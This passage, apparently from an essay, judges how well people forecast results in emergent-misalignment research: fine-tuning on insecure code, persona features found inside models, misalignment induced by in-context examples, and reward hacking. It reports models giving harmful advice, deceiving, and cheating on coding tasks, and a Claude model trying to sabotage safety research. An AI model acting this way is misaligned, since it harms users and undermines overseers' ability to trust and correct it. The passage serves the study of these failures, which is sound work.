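The accuracy of a forecast can also depend on which questions are used to judge it. Suppose that in 2024 someone had given a 20% chance that GPT-4o, after training on insecure code, would give misaligned answers to at least 10% of questions unrelated to code. The forecast would get a poor Brier score of 0.64 on the eight main questions, where the model reached that threshold, and an excellent 0.04 on the 48 preregistered questions, where it didn't. The survey respondents may have been badly wrong about whether anything like this would happen, or right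 that it would be rare, and the published accounts don't show which.

### Guesses made within days

Once the behaviour was known, people guessed at its cause and at what further experiments would find. Some of these guesses are better examples of forecasting than anything said about the original result, because they came before the relevant experiments.

Fraser suggested that OpenAI had trained GPT-4o both to write secure code and to avoid harmful advice, so reversing one lesson might reverse the other. He proposed repeating the experiment on a base model, which has learned to continue text but has not been trained as an assistant. If his theory is right, the effect should not appear there. *On Emergent Misalignment* called this experiment the top priority. It also reported that Claude 3.7 had given an 85% chance that the effect would appear in a base model, in a conversation about the paper.

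The effect did appear in models that had not yet been trained on human preferences, as Evans reported in *Emergent Misalignment*, a talk given later in 2025. This counts against Fraser's theory and gives Claude's forecast a Brier score of about 0.02. But the second *Nature* referee thought the test was too easy, because the researchers had to pose their questions to the base model as code to complete, which resembled the training examples. Betley and colleagues replied that the malicious completions often had nothing to do with security flaws. OpenAI researchers later found the effect in a version of GPT-4o without safety training, where the questions did not need to be posed as code.

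Fraser's guess was probably wrong, but it is still useful because it ruled something out, he named the experiment that could refute it, and other people ran experiments of that kind.

The pseudonymous commentator Janus predicted that the effect would be stronger in more capable models, and this has mostly held. GPT-4.1 showed the effect at higher rates than GPT-4o, and in a follow-up on three families of open models, rates rose with size in all but Gemma. The original paper had already reported that the effect was strongest in GPT-4o and one other model, so anyone who had read it would have been extending a known trend, but Janus admitted to not having read it. *On Emergent Misalignment* agreed with Janus and added a riskier prediction, that the effect will eventually peak because very capable models will recognise that the training concerns only code.

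Yudkowsky offered a guess about the mechanism, which he called extremely speculative. He suggested that training had tangled all good things together, so the model had a central discriminator between good and evil, and fine-tuning on insecure code had turned the model towards evil. The alternative was that writing secure code and treating people well are separate inside the model. Neither Yudkowsky nor the critic who questioned the rates attached probabilities to their predictions. The critic predicted, among other things, that base models would need many fewer training steps before they began to give misaligned answers.

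### Explanations from inside the models

Later in 2025, several teams looked inside misaligned models. Anna Soligo and colleagues found that separate training runs shifted a model's activations in similar directions, and that removing such a direction reduced the misalignment. OpenAI researchers split the activations into features and found a few that strongly influenced the misaligned behaviour. The strongest was a "toxic persona" feature, and several others responded to sarcasm, such as sarcastic advice or satire. Some of the models that reason in writing before they answer described themselves as adopting a "bad boy persona".

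These findings fit Yudkowsky's guess quite well, since misalignment in different areas does seem to share a mechanism. But they don't settle what that mechanism represents. A single direction would support the idea of a discriminator between good and evil, while a set of sarcastic and toxic characters would support people such as Daniel Kokotajlo, who had asked whether the model was picking the most salient persona that matched its training. A judge could defend either interpretation. To score the two ideas, someone would have had to say in advance how many separate features a "central" discriminator could have.

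Researchers also tried to explain why the model doesn't just learn to write bad code. Evans suggests that the text models learn from contains hardly any characters who are kind and honest about everything except Python, while generally malicious characters are more familiar. In 2026 Soligo and colleagues supported this with measurements. They trained a model to misbehave in only one area by penalizing changes to its other answers, but the broadly misaligned solution fitted the training examples better and was more robust to small changes in the weights.

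All of these teams already knew the behaviour they were explaining, so none of the explanations counts as foresight. Researchers could test them by collecting twenty narrow training sets that nobody has tried, measuring how strongly each one activates the persona features before any fine-tuning, and publishing a ranking of the expected misalignment. The test is worth running only if a simpler method, such as asking people to rate how malicious the examples look, would give a different ranking. OpenAI's researchers found that subtly bad advice caused slightly more misalignment than obviously bad advice, which suggests that the rankings might differ.

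### Predictions for new cases

Afonin, Andriianov and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment via In-Context Learning*, tested whether emergent misalignment requires fine-tuning. They left the models' weights unchanged and put examples of bad answers in the prompt. With 16 examples of bad advice from one area, most of the eleven models they tested gave some misaligned answers in other areas. For Gemini 3 Pro the rate was 21%. Anyone relying on the evidence available beforehand would have predicted no effect, since Betley and colleagues had found none in GPT-4o with up to 256 examples of insecure code in the prompt.

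Common misconceptions, such as the claim that London gets more rain than New York, were enough to produce the effect in eight of nine models. After reading just two such falsehoods, Gemini 3 Pro advised a user who needed money quickly to gamble their savings.

Afonin and colleagues proposed that two habits from training compete in the model, giving safe answers and continuing the pattern in the prompt. They therefore predicted that telling the model to put safety first would lower the rate of misaligned answers, and that telling it to put the context first would raise it. The table gives the rates when the prompt contains 16 common misconceptions.

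| Model | No instruction | Safety first | Context first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 24.2% | 1.2% | 41.2% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 3.8% | 0.0% | 7.5% |
| Grok 4 | 7.7% | 4.1% | 7.3% |
| Qwen3 Next 80B Thinking | 3.4% | 0.0% | 15.1% |

Seven of the eight changes went in the predicted direction. The exception was Grok 4, whose rate did not rise when the instruction favoured the context. Afonin and colleagues consider the prediction confirmed.

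The prediction was fairly safe, though. Almost any theory implies that a model will answer more safely when told to prioritise safety. The instruction to follow the examples is a better test, and the prediction held in three of the four models, but this result hardly distinguishes the proposed conflict from the persona account. If the examples suggest a careless or dishonest character, telling the model to follow them should strengthen that character too. The paper also presents the hypothesis, prediction and results together, without probabilities. A stricter version would preregister the expected size of each change for each model and include an instruction for which the two accounts imply different results. For example, the prompt could tell the model to copy only the format of the examples while answering as a reckless character would. The rate should rise if the persona matters most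 and fall if the pull of the context does.

A more realistic extension is to train a model on coding tasks that it can cheat on. OpenAI and Anthropic both tried this and got different results. According to Betley and colleagues, learning to cheat made OpenAI's model more deceptive and more likely to sabotage oversight, but not broadly misaligned. Evans reports that a Claude model that learned to cheat in Anthropic's experiment developed many kinds of bad behaviour unrelated to coding, and tried to sabotage safety research when the team used it on a real codebase. A forecast that cheating would lead to emergent misalignment would therefore have been wrong about OpenAI's model and right about Anthropic's, unless it specified the model, the training method and how many kinds of bad behaviour count as broad.
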